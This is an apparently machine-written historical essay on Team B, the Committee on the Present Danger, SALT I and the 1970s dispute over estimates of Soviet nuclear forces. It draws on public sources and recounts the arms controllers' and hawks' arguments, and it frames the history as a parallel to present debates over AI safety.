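# Team B, the Committee on the Present Danger and the comparison with today's disputes over AI safety

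## The dispute over Soviet nuclear power in the 1970s

Team B was a panel of outside experts who examined secret American intelligence on the Soviet Union in 1976. The panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, concluded that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other American intelligence agencies had underestimated both Soviet nuclear forces and the ambitions behind them. That November, some of the people involved helped launch the Committee on the Present Danger (CPD), a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending and against the arms agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union were then negotiating.

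Their opponents were arms controllers, the scientists, strategists and officials who held that negotiated limits on nuclear forces made war less likely. Arms controllers had helped shape American policy since the early 1960s and had contributed a good deal to détente, the easing of US-Soviet relations in the 1970s. By 1981 many had lost their posts, and CPD members held some of the same offices. There is still dispute over how much of that reversal the hawks brought about and how much resulted from Soviet conduct and the 1980 election. The question matters again because researchers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophe now face organised critics, some from national security and some from the technology industry.

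### Missiles, warheads and accuracy

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons survive a first strike, which is largely why the United States kept 656 missiles on 41 submarines in 1972. Strategists use the term mutual assured destruction when each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, required that American forces be able to kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

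Counterforce is the ability to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in hardened underground silos, so a Soviet planner who wanted to aim two warheads at each silo needed 2,108 warheads. In 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,618 ICBM launchers, counting those under construction, and none of its missiles could yet strike more than one target, so it had too few ICBM warheads for such an attack.

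Missiles with several warheads made it easier to attack an opponent's missile silos. The warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), can each be aimed at a different target. The United States began deploying the three-warhead Minuteman III in 1970. The Soviet SS-18, which entered service in the mid-1970s, came to carry eight warheads and later ten, and the Soviet Union eventually fielded 308 of them. With eight warheads each, those missiles would carry 2,464, enough to aim two at every American silo while using less than a fifth of the Soviet launchers. MIRVs also increased the advantage of firing first. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses at least one missile for every missile he destroys, but with eight warheads on a missile and two aimed at each silo, he can hope to destroy four.

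Throw-weight is the useful load a missile can deliver, and it roughly limits the number and size of the warheads the missile can carry. The Soviet SS-18 could lift about eight tonnes and the American Minuteman III about one. Hawks saw that ratio as a sign of what Moscow might do later. Arms controllers replied that the United States had chosen small missiles because its warheads were lighter and more accurate.

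The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of a missile's warheads land. By a standard formula, the chance that one working warhead destroys a silo is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²), where r is the greatest distance at which the explosion can destroy it. If r and the CEP are both 300 metres, the chance is one half. Halving the CEP to 150 metres raises the chance to about 94 per cent. Achieving the same gain without better accuracy would take a warhead eight times as powerful, because r grows only with the cube root of explosive power. CEP therefore mattered greatly to anyone worried about a first strike, but it was hard to observe. Satellites could photograph silos, but analysts had to infer accuracy from missile tests, and they had much less evidence from which to infer intentions.

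### The Soviet buildup and SALT I

In 1965 the Soviet Union had a little over 200 ICBM launchers, and the United States had roughly four times as many. The United States stopped at 1,054 in 1967, while the Soviet Union kept building and overtook the American total around the end of the decade. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) traced the Team B affair to this growth and to disagreement inside the intelligence agencies about what it meant. The number of launchers could not show whether the Soviet Union, after twenty years behind, wanted only to catch up or to gain a lasting lead.

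The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two agreements that make up SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one at a field of ICBM silos. The Interim Agreement, which was to last five years, froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

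| Interim Agreement, 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

Either side could add submarine launchers, up to its ceiling, only by scrapping older launchers. At the base levels the Soviet Union led by 2,358 launchers to 1,710. But the agreement did not cover bombers or the American nuclear forces stationed within reach of Soviet territory. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* credits the United States with a significant advantage in both, as well as with more missile warheads. People could therefore argue that either country was ahead by choosing what to count.

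The larger problem was what the negotiators left unresolved. They set no limit on warheads, throw-weight or accuracy, the quantities on which a counterforce attack depends. They banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones but could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The negotiating record in The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) includes a statement in which the American delegation regretted this and defined a heavy missile as any ICBM significantly larger in volume than the largest light one then in service. This definition did not bind the Soviet Union. A few years later it began putting the SS-19, with six warheads and several times the throw-weight of the missile it replaced, into silos that had held light missiles. The agreement did not ban mobile ICBMs either. The Americans wanted a ban because mobile launchers are hard to count, but the Soviet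 side refused, and the Americans settled for another statement of their own.

The office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, expected critics to complain that the SALT agreements did nothing to reduce the offensive threat (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972). Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty give both countries equal limits. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to limit each country to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Turning that agreement into a treaty, SALT II, took almost five more years. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) shows that American officials still listed the definition of a heavy missile and the means of verifying MIRVs among the unresolved issues.

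### The National Intelligence Estimate

American officials learned most of what they knew about these forces from National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgments. The NIE 11-3/8 series covered Soviet strategic nuclear forces and usually appeared once a year. Several agencies contributed to these estimates, though people often called them the CIA's. *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through 1985* (CIA, 1974) lists on its cover the intelligence arms of the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission as participants along with the CIA. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued the estimate on his own authority, and an agency that disagreed could record its dissent in the text.

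*Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996) explains that calling a judgment an "estimate" signaled to readers that it was to some degree speculative, however good the evidence behind it. The evidence was best for forces already in place. By the mid-1960s the agencies were getting much better at describing what the Soviet Union had and would have a few years later. Longer projections were less reliable, and the Senate committee thought the 1976 estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. Team B chose to challenge the agencies in these weaker areas.

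Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat who sat on the committee, wrote that the document could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending, along with the prospects for arms agreements. Arms control depended closely on intelligence, because under SALT I each country used its own satellites and sensors to check the other's compliance, without inspectors on the ground. Kay Oliver, the CIA's chief historian, argues in the foreword to Steury's volume that limits on the arms race became possible because Washington grew confident that it could detect any major new Soviet programme. Showing that the estimates were badly wrong would therefore also damage the case for the treaties.

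The way the agencies produced estimates was already in dispute, in an argument that the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, dates back to 1960. Until 1973 an Office of National Estimates did the work, and its board of ten to fifteen senior officers included many former academics. That year William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the office and gave the job to individual National Intelligence Officers. The change did not satisfy the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of outside advisers. In August 1975 its chairman proposed "competitive analysis", in which a second team would look at the same evidence and see whether it supported a different conclusion.

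### Experts and counter-experts

Political scientists call a body of advisers such as the arms controllers an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policymakers need there. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for weighing evidence, and a policy aim. Members of a profession need not share values, and a lobby may share a policy aim, but Haas thought that members of an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, would withdraw from the debate if they met evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. This demanding standard applies to hawks as much as to arms controllers.

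Such communities gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Officials seek advice after a shock or when they face an unfamiliar problem, and experts interpret the situation for them. Some of these experts then take posts in agencies and advisory bodies, where their view becomes routine. Haas suggests that a group in this position tends to last until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice. He also observes that when experts split into factions and the evidence is ambiguous, politics tends to settle the matter.

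Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, proposes that an epistemic community will find it harder to succeed when rival communities present conflicting evidence, and that more cohesive communities will do better. The studies she surveys also suggest that experts persuade more easily with respected numbers than with subjective judgments, and on natural systems more easily than on social ones. Nuclear strategy involves both kinds of system, since it depends on how a blast affects concrete and on what the Soviet leadership hoped to gain from its missiles. Some of the critics she reviews doubt the whole epistemic communities approach because, they argue, it takes experts' access to decision-makers for granted and overlooks the experts' self-interest.

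Counter-experts are people with their own credentials who organise to contest the experts a government relies on. The idea draws partly on Youde (2005), *The Development of a Counter-Epistemic Community*, which studies the South African government's challenge to the international consensus on AIDS. The parallel is loose, because scientists around the world condemned the South African position, whereas in 1976 there was no comparable consensus about Soviet aims. The challengers in 1976 also included Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I. The term "counter-experts" describes the hawks' role in the dispute and leaves open whether they were right.

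One network displaces another when it takes over the other's influence, and four kinds of loss would count as evidence. The loss of posts is the easiest to check, and these include running the arms-control agency, leading the delegation and sitting on advisory boards. People can also keep their titles but lose access to the president, in person or by telephone, when decisions are made. A shift in the official estimate would count if its drafters moved towards the challengers' view without new evidence to explain the change. A loss of public trust would show in opinion polls and, for a treaty, in the number of Senate votes a president can win.

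These losses need not happen together. In early 1977, weeks after Team B had finished, President Jimmy Carter put Paul Warnke, a leading advocate of arms control, in charge of both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the SALT delegation. It is also impossible to tell from a loss alone who caused it. A new president replaces appointees in any case, and a Soviet invasion could sink a treaty even if no committee had opposed it. Haas recommends tracing what the members of a group believed and did, comparing policy before and after they became active, and asking what would probably have happened without them, so the order of events in the 1970s matters.

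### Timeline, 1972–1981

- **26 May 1972:** Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I in Moscow.
- **1973:** Colby abolishes the Office of National Estimates.
- **November 1974:** Ford and Brezhnev agree on equal ceilings at Vladivostok.
- **August 1975:** The PFIAB proposes competitive analysis to Ford.
- **June 1976:** The PFIAB and the new Director of Central Intelligence, George H. W. Bush, settle the ground rules for three B Teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.
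- **11 November 1976:** The CPD announces itself, nine days after Carter wins the presidency.
- **December 1976:** Team B completes its report, and details of the exercise appear in the press.
- **18 June 1979:** Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II in Vienna.
- **December 1979 – January 1980:** Soviet troops invade Afghanistan, and Carter asks the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II, which it never ratifies.
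- **1981:** Ronald Reagan, himself a CPD member, takes office and appoints other members to senior posts, including the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

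## The arms controllers' case for negotiated stability

After 1945 many scientists who feared nuclear weapons wanted to abolish them or hand them to an international authority, as the United States itself proposed in 1946. The arms controllers, a group of American strategists and physicists, settled for a more modest goal around 1960, about ten years before the SALT talks opened in 1969. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should keep their weapons but negotiate over kinds and numbers so that neither had a reason to fire first. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, traces how this group formed, persuaded the American government and then, in his view, persuaded the Soviet one.

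### From RAND and the laboratories to the White House

Many of the strategists came from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the Air Force. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, spent much of the 1950s studying how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. In his 1958 RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he disputed that the hydrogen bomb had already produced a stalemate, a belief he attributed to Winston Churchill and almost everyone who wrote on military affairs. He thought a stalemate would last only as long as the victim of an attack could still hit back, and that keeping this ability took planning and money.

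Most of the physicists had worked in the wartime laboratories and gone on to advise the government. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was staff director of the Gaither committee, which in 1957 studied how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He became convinced that it was impossible. He later wrote that as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts, a major war would kill enormous numbers of people however much the United States spent on defence. Nitze, who drafted much of the committee's report and would be on the opposite side from Wiesner in the 1970s, concluded that the country needed more missiles and shelters.

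Wiesner then joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, which gave eighteen scientists direct access to President Dwight Eisenhower. In the autumn of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. The publishers quickly released an enlarged version as a book, and its first 20,000 copies sold out, which had never happened with a specialised work of this kind. A few months later President John F. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser, McNamara brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

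Adler argues that experts had unusual influence because nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders relied on the arms control community's theories and models to predict what one would be like. If having vulnerable missiles made the Americans quicker to fire, it did the same to the Soviets. It seemed to follow that the United States should stop aiming at Soviet missiles, and perhaps should not defend its own cities even if it could. Most senior officers found the theory odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes.

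### How the idea reached Moscow

The first attempt to explain this to the Soviet side failed. At a 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, Western experts often said they expected to convince their counterparts by logical argument, but the conference ended without agreement. In the early 1960s RAND's Soviet specialists still thought Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach. American and Soviet scientists kept meeting privately at the Pugwash conferences and, from 1965, in a smaller study group around the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty.

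Missile defence was the hard case for the arms controllers. At the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued in a paper that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would add warheads to overcome the other's defences. The Soviet Union was then preparing to defend Moscow. As late as 1967 its premier, Alexei Kosygin, insisted to President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara that defending one's own people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem, but his government signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

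Adler traces that treaty to ideas introduced by American experts. His evidence is good for the American side, where the people, posts and publications are all on record, but weaker for the Soviet side. In his own notes he lists other reasons Soviet leaders had for signing: they thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, they saw MIRVs coming, and they wanted recognised parity, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. In 1969 the Senate had let an American missile defence go ahead by the narrowest of margins. If the Soviet government expected to lose a race in missile defence, it had reason enough to agree to a ban, whether or not it accepted a theory of stability.

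The timing does not settle the matter either. One specialist dated the change in Soviet military doctrine to the end of 1966, and another to 1964–65. Both dates come after the first contacts between scientists, but also after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Soviet leaders may have learned more from the crisis than from any conference.

Other scholars have doubted that ideas alone did so much. James Sebenius, writing in the same issue of *International Organization* as Adler, treated an epistemic community as a coalition of believers that still has to bargain for what it wants. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives a larger part to Soviet scientists, who had their own arguments and needed to reach a few men at the top. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* applies Adler's idea to the nuclear programmes that the United States and Russia ran together in the 1990s. Many of those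 programmes faltered despite their promise, and observers have often blamed high politics and changing national interests. The safest reading of the 1972 treaty is that American experts and their Soviet contacts had an idea ready when the Soviet leadership came to want an agreement.

Adler also admits that the community was several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. That is looser than Haas's definition allows, and Cross argues that a less cohesive community has less influence. These divisions mattered in the 1970s, when some arms controllers wanted verified treaties and others hoped that American restraint would spread.

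### Why limits could serve both sides

The arms controllers started from the claim that neither side could escape retaliation. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in *To Cap the Volcano* (1969) that "politically the strategic arms race is in a stalemate." He thought the stalemate had begun with the first deliverable hydrogen bombs and would last as far ahead as anyone could see. Ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history", he wrote. Having watched presidents at work, he was sure that any real leader would regard the loss of even one city as a catastrophic blunder, whichever side analysts expected to have more weapons left after an exchange.

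Even if deterrence was that robust, the arms controllers thought some additional weapons were dangerous, not merely wasteful. The danger came from what the economist Thomas Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Suppose a leader puts the chance that the other side is about to strike at q. If he waits and the attack comes, he loses L₂, so his expected loss from waiting is q × L₂. If he fires first, he loses L₁, the damage the other side can still do in return. Firing first has the smaller expected loss only when q is greater than L₁/L₂.

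When both forces can survive an attack, L₁ is almost as large as L₂, and a leader does better to hold fire unless he is nearly certain of war. If striking first would halve the damage to his own country, he does better to strike once the probability of war exceeds one half. The other leader can make the same calculation, and his stronger temptation to fire raises q for both of them. A crisis could then produce a war that neither wanted. A submarine at sea is a good weapon by this test because it is hard to find and, in the 1970s, its missiles were not accurate enough to threaten silos. A large MIRVed missile in a fixed silo is about the worst, since it threatens the other side's silos and is a tempting target.

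Strategists say a balance has "crisis stability" when there is little temptation to fire first, and "arms race stability" when neither side feels driven to keep building. Ermarth (1978), in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, described the essence of American doctrine as deterring nuclear war while keeping the effort spent on arms and the anxiety about them fairly low.

McNamara explained in 1967 why arms races were hard to stop. He said the American lead in warheads was greater than his department had planned and more than the country required, because planners in the early 1960s had to insure against a huge Soviet buildup that Moscow could have undertaken but had not yet. He called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" and thought it operated whatever either side intended. In 1964 Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York had described the result more bluntly as "steadily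 increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", in a *Scientific American* article that Nitze called outrageous.

A limit that each side can check addresses both dangers. Once planners know how many launchers the other country is allowed, they can stop preparing for the largest force they can imagine. Verification only has to reveal a violation before it grows large enough to matter, and with thousands of warheads on each side, a few dozen hidden missiles would change little. Under SALT I, both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal forces, obligations they would not have without a treaty.

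This case for a treaty did not require trusting the Soviet government. On this version of the argument, even a hawk who believed the worst about Soviet aims could want a treaty, because a Soviet government that wanted superiority would be more dangerous without a ceiling on its arsenal than with one, provided that the ceiling covered the weapons that mattered.

Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, went further in *Apes on a Treadmill*, a 1975 article in *Foreign Policy*. He thought the superpowers were copying each other's weapons purchases with no gain to either. He expected that buying more weapons to make Moscow bargain would fail, because the Soviets were "far more apt to emulate than to capitulate". Being first off the treadmill, he wrote, was "the only victory the arms race has to offer". He proposed that the United States hold back some new strategic programmes, invite the Soviet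 Union to do the same, and review the results after about six months. If Moscow slowed its buildup, Washington would announce further steps.

Warnke's proposal for restraint needed a stronger assumption than the case for a treaty did, because restraint works only if the rival responds to it, while a verified ceiling can bind even an unwilling rival.

### The answer to the throw-weight argument

Warnke's article annoyed Nitze enough to prompt a reply, according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. In *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, Nitze argued that the Soviet lead in throw-weight would let Moscow destroy the American silos and keep enough in reserve to deter any response. Jan Lodal, who had worked on SALT on Kissinger's staff, answered in the same magazine that April with *Assuring Strategic Stability: An Alternative View*. He defended a treaty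 along the lines agreed at Vladivostok. He argued that the Soviet Union would gain no usable advantage from having more throw-weight left after such an exchange, because the United States could still destroy it.

The arithmetic supports him on this. In the late 1970s American silos held 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 504 older missiles with one, making 2,154 warheads. P. J. Friel, writing before SALT II was complete, put the American total at over 10,000 and the Soviet total at over 5,000. Even a perfect attack on the silos would therefore have destroyed only about a fifth of the American warheads. The Soviets might also have attacked bombers and submarines at their bases, but about half the missile submarines were usually at sea. Once the Navy had equipped 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles, which typically carried ten warheads each, the half of them at sea carried some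 2,500 warheads. Carter told Congress in 1979 that a single Poseidon submarine could destroy every large and medium-sized Soviet city.

A Soviet planner could not count on a perfect attack. Two warheads aimed at each silo would leave about 65 of the 1,054 American missiles if four in five warheads worked, each working warhead had a 94 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and the two succeeded or failed independently. They might not be independent, because the first explosion can wreck the second warhead as it arrives, an effect known as fratricide. If every first warhead that exploded wrecked the second, about 100 missiles would survive. Without fratricide, but with a CEP of 300 metres instead of 150, about 380 would survive.

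The planner had no way to test which of these figures was right, since nobody had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once at real silos. *Strategic Vulnerability*, a 1976 article by John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin in *International Security*, focused on uncertainties of this kind. The argument from uncertainty was strongest while Soviet accuracy was poor. As accuracy improved, the silos became more vulnerable, and the arms controllers had to base their case more on the submarines and bombers.

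They also objected to matching the Soviet missiles. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, proposed more accurate and more destructive American weapons, and that year's *Congressional Record* credits him with starting a national debate. The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, replied in 1975 that neither country had ever matched the other in everything. The United States had not copied Soviet 25-megaton missiles, and the Soviet Union had not matched American bombers or warhead numbers, yet neither had lost status. The federation thought imitation would be "positively dangerous" in this case, because the existing American force could survive an attack and respond once leaders were sure what had happened, and the United States would lose that advantage under Schlesinger's plan. It proposed instead that both countries give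 up land-based missiles.

Warnke and Nitze debated the strategic balance in front of Carter in July 1976, at a meeting that *The Nitze Scenario* reconstructs from a participant's notes. Warnke said the balance was "not too bad" and that a permanent SALT agreement was the best way to keep it that way. Without one, he warned, pressure from Congress and the allies would force the United States into new programmes that "would not mean anything in military terms". Nitze cited a study in which American retaliation in the mid-1980s would kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Others, including Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, soon to be Carter's Secretaries of State and Defense, answered that this was a worst case based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and where American warheads would be aimed.

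Nitze's own remedy gave the arms controllers another argument, because it would work best under a treaty that capped Soviet warheads. He wanted to move missiles at random among a large number of cheap shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit them all. Without a cap, the Soviet Union could defeat the scheme by adding a warhead for every new shelter, and its large throw-weight made that easy.

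### Soviet doctrine and the forecasts

Critics mainly doubted that Soviet leaders reasoned this way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* sets out the objection that the Soviet military, judging by its doctrine and forces, had never accepted that each side must remain vulnerable or that defending oneself could undermine deterrence. If so, Soviet leaders might see American restraint as an opportunity.

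Raymond Garthoff, who had served with Nitze on the SALT I delegation, gave the fullest answer in *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy* (1978). He drew on Soviet military writing, including the General Staff's restricted journal, and on what Soviet delegates had said in the talks. Soviet officers wrote about how to fight and win a nuclear war because preparing for one was their job. The political leadership, he argued, had accepted since the late 1960s that deterrence was mutual and that starting such a war would be suicidal. An essay in The New York Review of Books, drawing on Garthoff and the diplomat George Kennan, described the belligerent Soviet statements as largely domestic propaganda.

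The weapons the Soviet Union built and the treaties it signed are better evidence than either set of texts, but they support both readings. It gave up nationwide missile defence by signing the ABM Treaty, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to survive and win a nuclear war. But it later deployed the SS-18, a missile well suited to attacking silos. The Wilson Quarterly's *Strategic Arms Control* (1977) printed essays by Garthoff and by the hawkish strategist Colin Gray, and its editor listed Moscow's intentions among the questions that scholars and politicians still debated. Historians later got more evidence from Soviet archives.

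This objection weakens some parts of the case more than others. A nuclear war would destroy Soviet cities whether or not Soviet generals believed in mutual assured destruction, and a ceiling on warheads would limit a hostile force as well as a cautious one. SALT I, however, had limited launchers but not warheads or throw-weight. Nitze could fairly say that cutting launchers without cutting throw-weight might make a first strike easier, because the attacker would have fewer targets to hit. Critics had similar complaints about verification. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* cited signs that the Soviet Union was finding ways to hinder American monitoring, although the State Department and the arms-control agency had sent the Senate a report in February 1978 meant to calm such fears.

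The forecasts were harder to defend. In 1965 McNamara said that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to build a force as large as the American one. Within about five years they had more ICBM launchers than the United States, and Team B later made such low forecasts central to its case. The Soviet buildup was also hard to reconcile with the theory that each side built in response to the other, since it should have slowed once the United States stopped adding ICBMs. An essay that the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021) suggests that arms races may be largely an invention of polemicists and social scientists.

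The arms controllers could answer that the United States had never really stopped building. It froze its launchers but more than tripled its missile warheads during the 1970s, so Soviet planners had plenty to react to. That explains part of the Soviet buildup, but it gives less support to Warnke's hope that restraint would spread. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 without asking for anything in return, and the Soviet Union went on deploying SS-18s. By 1979 Brown, who had argued against Nitze in front of Carter three years earlier, was telling Congress that the Soviets built whether the United States built or cut.

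## Team B's case that the Soviet threat was underestimated

In 1979 Harold Brown complained that the Soviets kept building weapons regardless of what the United States did. Albert Wohlstetter, who had left RAND for the University of Chicago, had made a similar argument in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", published in *Foreign Policy* in the summer of 1974. Many people in Washington believed that the Pentagon routinely exaggerated Soviet plans, that Congress then paid for weapons the country did not need, and that Moscow built more in response. Wohlstetter checked the record to see whether the Pentagon had routinely exaggerated Soviet plans.

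### Wohlstetter's count

Each year in the 1960s the Secretary of Defense gave Congress a forecast of Soviet forces, usually as a range with a high and a low figure. Wohlstetter compared 51 of these forecasts, covering missile launchers and bombers, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the date each forecast was for. The real number was above the middle of the range in 49 cases and above the top in 42, and it was never below the bottom.

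If the forecasts had been independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of a result that lopsided would have been less than one in a trillion. That figure overstates the evidence because the forecasts overlapped in time and concerned a single buildup. One mistaken belief about Soviet aims, held for several years, could have produced most of the misses, and Wohlstetter thought something close to this had happened. In a second article that autumn, he added that American spending on strategic forces had been falling in real terms since around 1960, which is unusual for a country in an arms race.

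Critics, among them Michael Nacht of Harvard, objected to the choice of forecasts. By starting in 1962, Wohlstetter left out the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when official forecasts of Soviet forces were far too high. He also counted launchers and bombers but not missile defences, which American officials in the 1960s had expected the Soviet Union to build in much larger numbers than it did. The United States developed MIRVs partly to get through the defences they expected, so at least one overestimate contributed to an American weapons programme.

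These objections show that Americans did not always underestimate the Soviet Union, but they do little to excuse the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s, which mattered most to the dispute over silos. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misled as much as it informed. He conceded that the popular belief in a race was not unreasonable, since each country treated the other as its main adversary and watched its weapons programmes closely. More recently, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a Virginia research group, presented a study that updates both men's work and disputes the idea that American weapons programmes provoke an opponent's buildup.

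### The forces left after a first exchange

Nitze's January 1976 article, "Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente", was about what the Soviet Union could do with the weapons Wohlstetter had counted. In the scenario, as *The Nitze Scenario* sets it out, Soviet missiles destroy the American silos while sparing most civilians, and Moscow tells the president to surrender. He can still fire from submarines and bombers, but his targets are cities whose people the Soviet government has already evacuated or sheltered, and the Soviet Union will then destroy American cities with the weapons it has held in reserve. Surrendering saves a hundred million American lives.

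Surrender was very unlikely, but Nitze's argument did not depend on the attack happening. He thought the Soviet Union would take more risks everywhere else once both governments could see how such an exchange would end. He feared that the United States would have to back down in the next such crisis, as the Soviet Union had in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The arithmetic is simplest for ICBMs alone. Under the SALT I launcher totals, the Soviet Union led by about 1.5 to 1. If it fired 264 SS-18s with eight warheads each, enough to aim two at every American silo, and 65 American missiles survived, it would have 1,354 ICBMs left, a lead of about 21 to 1. It would have used only a sixth of its ICBMs. A planner could see from that ratio why Nitze was alarmed.

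But the ratio depends heavily on what one counts. If one includes both sides' submarine missiles and assumes that only half the American ones survive, the Soviet lead falls to about 5 to 1, and most of the remaining American missiles are at sea. Nitze preferred to measure throw-weight, and printed two charts by his former assistant T. K. Jones that projected an immense Soviet lead within a decade. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* put the Soviet advantage in throw-weight at up to 120 per cent, but reported that the United States had almost twice as many missile warheads. Paul Doty told the magazine that hawks based their arguments on the throw-weight figure and doves on the warhead figure.

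Throw-weight was a reasonable concern in a ten-year forecast, because a country with large missiles can add warheads later. The case was weaker where it inferred a political result from a ratio of nuclear forces. Nitze cited the Cuban missile crisis, but in 1962 the United States had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean as well as more nuclear weapons, so the crisis cannot show which advantage made Moscow retreat. Nitze's biographer also suspects that Nitze confused strategic stability with American superiority, since he always judged the world safer when the United States was ahead.

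### Photographs and purposes

That summer Nitze became an adviser to Team B, whose ten members and advisers were already known for taking a darker view of Soviet strategy than the intelligence agencies did. In their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), they admitted that the twelve weeks they had were too short and that the report was flawed as a result. They also said they would describe what Soviet leaders wanted without judging whether those leaders could get it.

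The most persuasive part of the report is an annex that follows the NIEs from 1962 to 1975. It compares the explanations that accompanied the numbers Wohlstetter had compared. In 1964 the estimators did not believe that Moscow aimed to match the American force. By 1967, after the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers had tripled in two years, they concluded that Moscow aimed to narrow the American lead. In 1970 they thought the aim was parity and called the reasons for the buildup "neither complex nor obscure". In 1973 they wrote that the Soviet effort went beyond keeping up with the competition. Each time, they raised their estimate of Soviet ambitions only to roughly the level that Soviet forces had already reached or soon would.

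The panel pointed out that Air Force intelligence had made a better forecast from the same evidence. In a footnote to the 1966 estimate, it predicted that Moscow would refuse to stay inferior and would set out to catch up. The correct forecast was therefore available at the time, but this does not show that the Air Force had a better method. Its analysts had also given the highest forecasts during the missile gap, and analysts who always predict a large buildup will be right whenever one occurs.

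Team B blamed the agencies' errors on the kind of evidence they trusted. Satellites and listening devices supplied "hard" data about weapons, while the evidence about Soviet purposes was "soft" and came from Soviet military writing, speeches, history and a few human sources, whom analysts suspected of spreading disinformation. The panel thought the agencies had put more work into studying each Soviet missile than into asking why Moscow wanted such a force, and called this a case of "technology turning from tool into master".

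Analysts who avoided the question of what Soviet forces were for still had to assume an answer, because nobody can forecast a force ten years ahead without one. According to the panel, analysts who left the assumption unstated tended to base it on their own values. Team B called this mirror-imaging and traced it to three American traditions: commerce, which led people to expect both sides to profit from a deal; democracy, which made rule by an elite seem abnormal; and the protection of the oceans, which made war seem an interruption of normal life. Analysts with this background would expect Soviet leaders to want security, then parity, and then more money for consumers.

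The panel disputed the idea that Russia armed out of fear of invasion. It said that Russia had probably invaded other countries more often than they had invaded it, and had come out of the Second World War larger than it went in. The panel also disputed the idea that Moscow mainly reacted to threats. It said that when China became a danger in the 1960s, the Soviet Union built a new army in the Far East and left its forces in Europe where they were. The panel saw no sign that Soviet leaders wanted to cut military spending to raise living standards.

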